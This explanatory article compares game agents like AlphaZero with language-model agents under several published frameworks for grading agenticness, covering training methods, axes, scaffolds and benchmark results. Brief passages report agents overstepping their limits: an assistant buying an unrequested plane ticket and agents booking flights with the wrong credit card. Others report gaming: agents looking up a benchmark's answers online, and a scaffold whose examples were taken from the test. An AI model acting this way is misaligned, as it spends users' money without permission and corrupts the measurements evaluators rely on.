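# Scoring AlphaZero-class game agents and language-model agents on published scales of agenticness

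## Game agents, language-model agents and the idea of grading agency

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer system that takes actions to pursue a goal while people direct only part of what it does. Researchers use the term for systems as different as chess programs and assistants that shop online and write software. Since 2023, several groups have published scales that treat agency as a matter of degree. A system's agenticness is the degree to which it has the properties that such a scale associates with being an agent.

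The scales have to cover two kinds of system that have little in common. A game agent here means a system like AlphaZero, which combines a search through possible future moves with a neural network that learns a game mainly by playing against itself. It plays its game better than any human but acts only on a board. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that its outputs become actions. It can take on a huge variety of tasks, and its actions can have effects well outside the computer.

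### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how its makers started from a network with random settings and gave it the rules and the result of each finished game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. AlphaZero had no human games to study and no hand-written advice about good positions. Its makers gave it only minor help beyond this, such as an input format that matched the grid of the board and a cap on the length of games.

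The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number, the value, which estimates how the game will end. These are quick guesses, so the program looks ahead before each move. During training it ran 800 simulated continuations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly and that had turned out well so far. It then favoured the moves it had explored most often.

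Look-ahead search makes a game agent much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, of 3,055 for the bare network and 5,185 for the full program with search. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of games. This difference in strength is why the definition of "game agent" above includes both the network and the search.

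Training joins the network and the search in a loop. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. Afterwards the training procedure adjusts the network so that its value comes closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search. In symbols, it reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v the value that the network predicted, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's own. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets to learn from.

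Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialised chips. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none, although it examined about 80 thousand positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The formula refers only to the game, and AlphaZero's whole goal is z, the game's result.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

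Published agenticness scores for game agents are mostly for AlphaGo rather than AlphaZero. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems: the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, the language model Claude 3.5 with tools, Waymo's self-driving car and AlphaGo, the oldest member of AlphaZero's family. Applying the AlphaGo scores to AlphaZero requires knowing how the two programs differ.

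Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved it through self-play. They also trained a second network to evaluate positions. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

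AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and used one network in place of AlphaGo's two. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A comparison network of the same design, trained on human games, was better at predicting human experts' moves but lost to the self-taught player.

AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi. When it looks ahead, it uses the rules to work out which position follows each imagined move, which moves are legal there and whether the game has ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which has to learn a model that does this job. Its makers describe it as working without any knowledge of the rules, but their appendix adds that the program still receives the list of legal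 moves for the position actually on the board.

| System | Human games in training | Games | Rules during look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes, followed by self-play | Go | Given |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Go | Given |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Chess, shogi, Go | Given |
| MuZero (2019) | None | Chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games | Learned, apart from the legal moves in the current position |

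The entry "chess, shogi, Go" for AlphaZero covers separate instances that DeepMind trained for each game, so the AlphaZero that plays chess cannot play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong, but the generality belongs to the training method.

During play, a trained AlphaZero does much the same thing as AlphaGo. It searches ahead for a win in one particular game, guided by a neural network. Scores for AlphaGo's goal or its effect on the world should therefore apply to AlphaZero with little change. Scores that depend on how the system learned, or on how many games the method covers, are less safe to transfer.

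### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A model that writes "order 200 grams of cocoa" places an order only if other software acts on that text. This software is called the scaffold, and it supplies the model with tools, memory and the action loop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the recent class of AI agents as powerful general-purpose models plus scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use.

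Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, give a small example. A user types "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight", and some time later the ingredients arrive at the door with a printed recipe. In between, a typical scaffold would work like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, together with standing instructions (the "system prompt") and a list of the available tools.
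2. The model writes a list of ingredients and a request to search for shops that deliver.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model picks a shop and writes an order, which the scaffold submits.
5. The loop continues, with the recipe and the delivery details, until the model writes that the task is complete.

The user named neither a shop nor a recipe. The model chose both, and the scaffold carried out the choices.

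Changing the scaffold changes the agent, even when the model stays the same. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant for supplies to make a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company that runs the assistant could have prevented this by requiring the user's approval before any purchase, which would have made the agent much more restricted without changing the model.

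A language-model agent can do whatever its tools allow, and adding a tool may take a programmer an afternoon. AlphaZero has no real counterpart to adding tools. Its chess network chooses from a fixed set of 4,672 encoded moves, and the program masks out the illegal ones.

### Why researchers grade agency

Classifying systems as agents or non-agents, the obvious alternative to grading agency, depends heavily on the definition used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts as an agent anything that we can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which includes AlphaZero, language-model agents and thermostats. A 2024 definition by Masterman and colleagues calls AI agents "language model-powered entities", which excludes AlphaZero regardless of what it does. We learn little from either classification about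 how AlphaZero and a language-model agent differ.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as a binary property because the disciplines that study it mean different things by it. They instead list characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They give the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would go through the related work on the internet by itself. The user would not need to say which papers were relevant, or be able to. They add that WebGPT, an early language model with web access, could already do this to some extent.

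Other systems could fall between the search engine and the automatic reviewer. One might find the papers and leave the reading to the user, while another might read and summarise them but wait for approval before including each one. No single step stands out as the point where a tool becomes an agent. Shavit and colleagues reach the same view from a different starting point. They find "no clear line" between agents and the language models of 2023, and they treat agenticness as a matter of degree. They also count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an earlier generation of agentic system, so on their view game-playing programs belong on the scale.

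The two systems in the literature-review example are unusually easy to compare, though, because they do the same task and differ in how much of the work the person has to do or spell out. AlphaZero and a shopping assistant share no task, so they can only be compared property by property, and the result may depend on which properties a framework includes.

Grading agency also has a practical purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that without grades, regulators would apply the same standards to very different systems, burdening harmless ones and leaving gaps in the oversight of dangerous ones. They take as their model the regulation of self-driving cars, which already uses six levels of driving automation.

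Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and deploy the systems. Chan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that people who rule out machine agency from the start will fail to notice when they hand decisions over to machines. They distinguish agency from consciousness and from responsibility, which stays with humans. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) similarly uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" only as shorthand for computational processes. A high score for agenticness therefore does not imply that a system has an inner life.

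Grading agency still leaves some yes-or-no judgements. Chan and colleagues themselves write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product. A reader who treats agency as a matter of degree would probably take this to mean very little agency. Game agents also run without help inside a closed space, so the remark suggests that skill and independence may not be enough for a high overall grade.

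### Axes, levels and profiles

A framework for grading agenticness grades systems along axes, each of which is a single property, such as autonomy. Some frameworks divide an axis into levels. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy axis starts at A.0, where a system can act only as the person or group in charge of it dictates, and a higher level, A.3, is intermediate autonomy.

An agentic profile lists a system's level on each axis of a framework, without combining the levels into a total. The term comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. A later article in *Nature*, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), also uses the term, with the same four axes.

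Levels of this sort form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no defined distances between them, like finishing positions in a race. A.3 is more autonomous than A.2, and A.2 more than A.1, but the scale doesn't establish that the two steps are equal, or that a step in autonomy counts as much as a step in generality. This makes it difficult to rank two systems overall when each is ahead on some axes, though not when one is ahead on all of them.

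Comparing AlphaZero with language-model agents requires determining which axes each kind of system scores higher on, and whether combining those scores into a single ranking is justified.

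## Choosing among the published frameworks

At least five published frameworks have axes that fit both game agents and language-model agents. They have different purposes, and the choice among them can change the result of a comparison. For example, AlphaZero taught itself to judge chess positions, while older chess programs relied on hand-written rules. This difference makes AlphaZero more autonomous under one framework but has no effect under another.

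### Frameworks for governing AI

Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harms of new AI systems instead of reacting to them afterwards. They chose the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They name four properties that increase a system's agency:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal that people have set without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
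- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

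Chan and colleagues relate these properties to principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). For example, a client hires a lawyer without explaining how to argue the case, and the lawyer acts on the client's behalf in a case that may take years. In their framework, people are the principals and algorithmic systems are the agents.

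Shavit and colleagues had a more practical aim. They wanted the companies that develop agents, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them to agree on who should do what to prevent harm. For them, a system is more agentic if it can adapt its behaviour to achieve difficult goals in complicated settings while people supervise it only lightly. They break this down into four components and give an example of each:

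- Goal complexity covers how challenging the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law scores higher than one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity covers the settings in which the system can succeed, such as whether they span several domains, involve many parties, last a long time or require several tools. A system that plays any board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
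- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to new or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff score higher than an automated service that follows rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with limited human supervision. A car that can drive itself in certain circumstances scores higher than an ordinary car.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their axes from seven definitions of an agent. They found autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity in all seven. They added generality, although they acknowledge that some of the definitions don't mention it explicitly. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is a system's causal impact, which depends on how much control the system has and how much its environment matters to people. Goal complexity increases when a goal requires a long plan, has many parts,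 or involves trade-offs and constraints. Generality is the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks.

Each axis has levels from 0 to 5 and informs a different decision about oversight. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor an agent, and efficacy affects how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single sector are enough.

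Kasirzadeh and Gabriel released the framework as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published it on 12 August 2026 as "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance". According to its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, the article again provides gradations and profiles. The levels discussed here are those of the preprint.

### Frameworks for comparison and shared vocabulary

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers a philosophical account that covers humans, animals and AI systems together. It therefore can't require an agent to have evolved or to have a biological brain. Dung proposes five dimensions:

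- Goal-directedness means that the system seeks out certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it. Even bacteria have a little of it, while a pocket calculator has none.
- Autonomy means that the system functions without deliberate outside intervention. At a minimum it starts acting by itself, and at a high level it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
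- Efficacy means that its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning follows Chan and colleagues' definition of long-term planning, with the added condition that the system has learned to value some outcomes for what they make possible later.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

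Dung treats goal-directedness as the foundation of the other four dimensions. A robot that moved at random might affect the world without any help, but Dung would not count it as an agent. None of the dimensions presupposes consciousness, so researchers can assess a system's agency without first settling whether it has experiences.

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) argues that AI researchers can't properly compare or reproduce results when the meaning of a basic term like "agent" varies so much. Bent cites two papers from a prominent AI conference that both centred on "agents". In one, the agents were language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they learned to play hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

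Bent's framework has two stages. A system must first meet three minimum requirements: it must change its environment in a measurable and lasting way, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep a representation of its environment between interactions. Systems that pass then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to operate consistently over time using memory.

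AlphaZero might fail at the first stage. Bent requires goals to adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets", and AlphaZero always aims for the best result under the same rules. Its moves also change only a board, which the next game resets. It does plan many moves ahead and keep track of the position, so one could argue for including it. But a strict reading would exclude AlphaZero and include a standard robot vacuum cleaner, which Bent grades as an agent. Language models with tools are also borderline, and Bent would judge each system by how it works.

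### Matching the axes

The table below groups the axes by what they grade. The matches are approximate, and some axes appear in more than one row.

| What the axis grades | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Dung | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal at all | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Goal complexity (above level 0) | Goal-directedness | Minimum requirement |
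| Difficulty and structure of goals | – | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | – | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Reaching a goal without being told how | Underspecification | No separate component | Autonomy; top level of goal complexity | – | – |
| Planning ahead | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Part of goal complexity | Planning | Goal-directed behaviour; temporal coherence |
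| Acting without supervision | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy; efficacy | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| Range of tasks or settings | – | Goal complexity; environmental complexity | Generality | – | Part of goal-directed behaviour |
| Learning and coping with the unexpected | – | Adaptability | – | Autonomy (high level) | Learning and adaptation; autonomy |
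| Acting for reasons | – | – | – | Intentionality | – |

Bent makes the same kind of partial match, pairing Shavit and colleagues' independent execution with Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. This fits Chan and colleagues' view that autonomy is closest to directness of impact, though they see some overlap between autonomy and their other three properties. They avoid using "autonomy" as a property because it combines things they want to keep separate. Bent also groups goal complexity with long-term planning. This match is looser, because a very difficult goal, such as finding the one winning move in a chess position, can still take little time.

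Underspecification is the property most easily lost when moving between frameworks. Shavit and colleagues write that people have not specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance, but none of their four components measures this directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it between autonomy, which includes working without step-by-step guidance, and goal complexity, which includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives only at its top level.

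Frameworks can also use the same word differently. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy concerns how much direction a system needs while it acts. A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions and AlphaZero both play without help, so this definition gives no reason to rate them differently. Dung would consider AlphaZero more autonomous because it learned how to judge a position. In Dung's view, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 partial autonomy for what it does after the prompt.

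The frameworks define efficacy differently enough to reverse the ranking of a language model and a game-playing program. Dung argues that a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy because people have to act on its text, while a program that plays a video game has low efficacy because it controls a virtual world directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give more credit for influencing the real world through people than for the same degree of control over a simulation, and they rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact is closer to Dung's efficacy here because it concerns effects without a human in between.

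A fixed objective counts in a system's favour in one framework and against it in another. Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if built for a particular quantifiable objective, and AlphaZero fits that definition very well. Bent holds that optimising a fixed target is not enough for agency. Anyone who calls AlphaZero "highly goal-directed" therefore needs to say which framework they are using.

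### Whether generality belongs to agenticness

Shavit and colleagues write that agenticness is conceptually distinct from how general a system's capabilities are, though greater generality may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent in some contexts. However, two of their components depend on breadth. A system scores higher on goal complexity if it can achieve a wider range of goals, and higher on environmental complexity if it plays more board games.

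One way to reconcile the two is to treat generality as a resource that agents use. A language model that only answers questions can cover hundreds of subjects and still do very little in the world. With tools, it can use that breadth to pursue many more goals. But the definition of goal complexity doesn't make this distinction. It combines how challenging a system's goals would be for a human with how wide a range of goals the system can pursue. Beating a world-champion program at chess would be extremely challenging for a human, but a trained AlphaZero can pursue only a tiny range of goals, so two careful people could give it quite different scores for goal complexity.

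Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by giving generality its own axis, mainly because it matters for policy. Specialised agents are unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas general ones may carry risks from one area to another or behave unexpectedly in contexts that nobody planned for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect general agents to displace a wider range of workers.

These are good reasons for regulators to measure generality, but they don't establish that a more general system is more of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings give some evidence against this. They assign the same level of generality to ChatGPT-3.5, which only converses, and to Claude 3.5 with tools, which can operate a computer. These systems differ in much of what people mean when they distinguish a chatbot from an agent, but the generality axis doesn't capture that difference.

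The frameworks of Chan and colleagues, Dung, and Bent have no separate axis for generality. EY's consultancy page *Simply explained* includes it among six dimensions of agenticness, but as one of four that are secondary to goal complexity and independent execution. The disagreement matters for comparing AlphaZero with language-model agents because generality is one of their largest differences. Readers who think generality is separate from agenticness can ignore its level in an agentic profile, but not if someone adds the levels together or scores generality as part of goal complexity.

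### Levels and published ratings of game agents

Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework and Bent's supply a full set of levels. Chan and colleagues define their properties as matters of degree but don't divide them into levels, and Shavit and colleagues do the same with their components. A scorer using Chan's or Shavit's framework can say that one system has more of a property than another, but would have to invent a rating such as "level 3". Dung's account describes minimal and high forms of several dimensions but has no common scale.

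Of the two frameworks with full levels, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's includes a rating of a game agent, AlphaGo. Bent assesses characters run by language models in a simulated town, a language-model personal assistant, a robot vacuum cleaner and an imagined scientific research system, and calls these assessments purely illustrative. Shavit and colleagues mention Deep Blue as an earlier agentic system but do not grade it.

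Dung comes closest to a philosophical comparison of game-playing systems with language models, although it is scattered through the paper and has no overall score. On goal-directedness, Dung thinks that people can sometimes understand reinforcement-learning systems as trying to maximise their rewards, and that the best way to predict sufficiently complex language models is to treat them as trying to predict text accurately. Game-playing systems do better than language models on autonomy and efficacy, for the reasons given above.

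Dung also credits reinforcement-learning systems with at least minimal planning. They are trained to maximise total reward over time, so they learn to take actions that are rewarded only later. Dung considers AlphaGo's use of simulated continuations enough to show some planning ability. By contrast, a chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next has severely limited long-term planning. On intentionality, Dung suggests that some present or near-future reinforcement-learning systems with a model of their environment might meet a demanding test for having beliefs. But Dung's proposal requires reflection on reasons as well as beliefs.

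Together, these remarks favour game-playing systems over language models, but they do not settle the comparison with language-model agents, because Dung's negative judgements on efficacy and autonomy concern language models "without augmentation". A scaffold changes both, since its loop can keep the model acting for many steps after a single request. Memory can also remove the limit that Dung identifies in chatbots.

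Dung supplies a rule for overall comparisons. One system has higher agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one, a relation known as dominance. When each system is higher on some dimension, the rule does not rank either above the other.

### Using the properties to define agents

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, uses Chan and colleagues' four properties to decide which systems to include, but does not rank them by those properties. Inclusion therefore doesn't show whether one listed agent is more agentic than another.

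Work from 2026 shows some agreement on the core properties of agentic AI, but none on a complete list. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found no generally accepted definition. One common approach was to define agentic AI by a system's ability to pursue a goal independently. Raji and Bashir group Singapore's official framework of January 2026 with these definitions. The framework describes agentic AI in terms of planning over several steps to reach set objectives, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, likewise report that the prevailing definitions rely mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness.

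AlphaZero fits this core fairly well, since it chooses its moves without help and pursues a clear goal. But we can't learn much from Raji and Bashir's review about how researchers regard game agents. They deliberately left out papers on traditional AI and on physical devices such as drones, to concentrate on software that people now call agentic.

Other recent accounts place more emphasis on what people leave unspecified. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes people giving an AI system a goal and constraints and leaving it to work out the means. Its example is a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way to their destination. This is very close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification.

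Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and active in open environments. An environment is open in Foster's sense if the agent has to interpret observations and tools whose effects no complete model of the task describes. Foster grants that earlier systems had some or all of these properties. For Foster, the more important difference is that agents based on large general-purpose models can take a goal in ordinary language and work out what to do without designers supplying an explicit model of how each action changes the situation.

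AlphaZero receives such a model, namely the rules it uses during look-ahead. MuZero complicates the distinction because it learns most of its model, and Foster accepts that reinforcement-learning systems can behave in ways their designers did not anticipate. Even so, a board game is very far from an open environment. Foster's criteria therefore favour language-model agents much more than a definition based on autonomy and goal-directedness would. This fits Foster's aim of explaining what is new about current agents, but it makes the criteria poorly suited to a neutral comparison of the two kinds of system.

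### Which framework suits which purpose

For risk governance, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework is the best starting point. It has levels, it separates independence from impact, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have already used it on a game agent and a language model with tools. Regulators should apply it to a particular use of a system. In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) point out that the same language model can have a very different agency profile when it summarises articles than when it supports medical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy levels as heuristics and want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine them.

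Chan and colleagues' properties suit a verbal description or an early look at what could go wrong with a new kind of system. They separate how much people have to spell out from how directly the system acts, which makes it easier to see where human control is weakening. Shavit and colleagues' components are more useful when adaptability is the main concern, or when deciding how developers, deployers and users should share responsibility. Bent's dimensions add memory and learning, which helps researchers who need to state in a paper exactly what kind of agent they tested. Those who work on game agents would first have to argue that their systems meet Bent's minimum requirements.

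Dung's account is best for philosophical comparison, especially across humans, animals and machines. It is the only one of the five with a dimension for acting on reasons, which matters to some theories of moral status. It would be a poor basis for safety rules on its own, because its idea of autonomy combines learning with the ability to start acting unprompted, and a regulator might want to treat those very differently.

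Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels make a sensible main scale for scoring AlphaZero against language-model agents. Their framework absorbs underspecification and long-term planning into broader axes, so these two properties need separate scores, which can be based on Chan and colleagues' definitions. Shavit and colleagues' environmental complexity and adaptability fill two further gaps. Anyone who combines these frameworks should label each score with its source and avoid counting the same property twice. For instance, a long plan can raise the scores for both Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity and Chan and colleagues' long-term planning.

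## Deciding exactly which system gets the score

"AlphaZero" and "a language model" can each refer to several things, and the level a scorer assigns can depend on which one they mean. A scorer who credits AlphaZero with learning three games is scoring the training method, since each game needed its own training run, while one who looks at how it picks a chess move is scoring a single trained program. The differences are larger for language models, because the same model can be used in a plain chat window or given access to a company's email.

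### The parts of a game agent

The developers use the names loosely. Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero an algorithm in the AlphaZero paper, but they mostly call it a program in the paper that introduced it. The name could reasonably refer to four things: the learning algorithm, the trained network alone, the network with search, or the installation that plays a match. The installation is the network with search on particular hardware, with a time limit and with people who start the games and deal with technical problems.

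The two best-known results of "AlphaGo Zero" belong to two different networks, which Silver and colleagues trained from scratch in separate runs of the same learning algorithm. The network from the three-day run won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. The other run used a larger network and took about 40 days and 29 million games. That network reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

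Unlike a trained player, the learning algorithm also regularly tested new versions of the network in 400-game matches against the best version so far. A new version took over only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaGo Zero therefore worked without human intervention for 40 days if training counts as part of the agent's activity, but for no longer than a single game of Go if it doesn't.

The difference between the network alone and the network with search is easier to measure. Silver and colleagues entered the 40-day network in the rating tournament as a separate player that always made the move it gave the highest probability. It scored 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program with five seconds per move. Extending the usual Elo formula that far would make the full program the favourite by more than 100,000 to 1. Nobody has tested odds like that, but the network alone would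 almost never win.

The bare network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion, was rated 3,144 with its own search running on 176 graphics processors. The bare network was rated 89 points lower, which implies that it would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan. Because the network learned by imitating the search's choices, comparing its ratings with and without search shows what search adds during play but not what it contributed to training.

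This huge difference in strength would change few of the levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework. With or without search, the system plays only Go, affects only a simulated board and pursues a single goal. The clearest difference is in planning, because the bare network doesn't examine future positions before it moves. The small change in levels fits Shavit and colleagues' view that agenticness is conceptually distinct from how well a system performs a task.

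The published rating of "AlphaGo" is similarly ambiguous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the AlphaGo Zero paper for it, but they describe a system that learned partly from professional games, whereas AlphaGo Zero used none. The mismatch probably matters little, because their levels don't depend on how a system learned.

### The parts of a language-model agent

In the narrowest sense, a language model is its weights, the numbers that training produced. Adding a scaffold makes it an agent, and the deployed product adds real accounts, real users and permissions.

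In a scheduling assistant described by Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI developed the model, GPT-4, and runs the infrastructure that connects it to tools such as an environment for executing code. Another company builds the app by designing the interface, writing the system prompt and supplying an email template for invitations. A customer then starts a session and says what needs scheduling.

Suppose the company sells two versions of this assistant. One sends the invitations itself, and the other saves them as drafts until the customer approves them. Both have the same weights and tools, but only the first can fill other people's calendars without a customer's approval. A score for "GPT-4" or "GPT-4 with email" would miss this difference.

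### How much the scaffold changes measured results

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested how much results depend on the scaffold. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. On some benchmarks they ran each model with two scaffolds, one built by specialists for that kind of task and a generalist one with the same set-up on every benchmark.

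The table gives some of their results on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified Mini consists of 50 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of computational research papers.

| Model and reasoning setting | Benchmark | Generalist scaffold | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 6% | 54% |
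| GPT-5, medium | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench Hard | 36% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | CORE-Bench Hard | 38% | 24% |

With the generalist scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 looks far better at fixing software than o4-mini, but the two are level with the specialised scaffold. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on the software benchmark and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. The best scaffold can also depend on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, o4-mini at its low setting succeeded on 32% of tasks with the SeeAct scaffold and 18% with Browser-Use, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 28% with SeeAct and 38% with Browser-Use.

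Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most combinations, and on a 50-task benchmark each task is worth two percentage points. Small gaps therefore mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 48 points. The models date from 2025, and the effect may be larger or smaller for newer ones. Some very low scores may also reflect a model and a scaffold that didn't work together. OpenAI's o3 solved none of the software problems with the generalist scaffold and 46% with the specialised one, so the zero probably doesn't mean that the model was unable to fix software.

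Success on a benchmark bears on axes that concern reliability, such as Shavit and colleagues' independent execution, where success rates of 6% and 54% would support very different judgements, but it isn't itself a level of agenticness. A scaffold can also move two axes in opposite directions. The specialised software scaffold makes the model better at one kind of work by giving it a custom interface for editing code, while the generalist scaffold handled research papers and airline customer service as well as code.

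Sometimes the scaffold contains the answers. One scaffold for the airline benchmark included worked examples that turned out to come from the test itself, so its scores could not be credited to the models. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all of that scaffold's results.

### Capability, permission and use

After specifying the model and the scaffold, a scorer still has to choose whether to score capability, permission or use. Capability is what the system can do with its present tools, permission is what the people in charge allow it to do, and use is what it does when it runs. A shopping assistant might have a working payment tool, need approval for every purchase, and spend nearly all its time comparing prices.

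What AlphaZero can do, what it is allowed to do, and what it does hardly differ. It can make any legal move, is allowed to make any of them, and makes one whenever its turn comes.

Language-model agents can do things that their instructions forbid. When agents failed tasks on CORE-Bench Hard or on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, their final answers broke an explicit instruction more than 60% of the time. Many of those instructions may have been minor, but Kapoor and colleagues also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card and others that looked up a benchmark's answers online. A limit stated only in the prompt is much weaker than withholding the tool, so a description of the system should specify how each limit is enforced.

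The frameworks differ in which of these they ask about, and Chan and colleagues differ from one property to the next.

| Framework | Wording | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification | The system "can accomplish" a goal | Capability |
| Chan and colleagues: directness of impact | Its actions "affect the world" without a human in between | Use, within what people permit |
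| Chan and colleagues: goal-directedness | It "acts as if" built for an objective | Use |
| Chan and colleagues: long-term planning | It is "designed/trained" to make linked decisions or long-range predictions | How its makers built it |
| Shavit and colleagues | What the system "can" or "could" achieve | Capability, including the scaffold |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | What the system "can" do or is "able to" do | Capability in a given deployment; for autonomy, also the role left to people |
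| Dung: autonomy and efficacy | How the system functions and what its behaviour affects | Mainly use |
| Bent: minimum requirements | The system changes its environment and pursues goals through plans | Mainly use |

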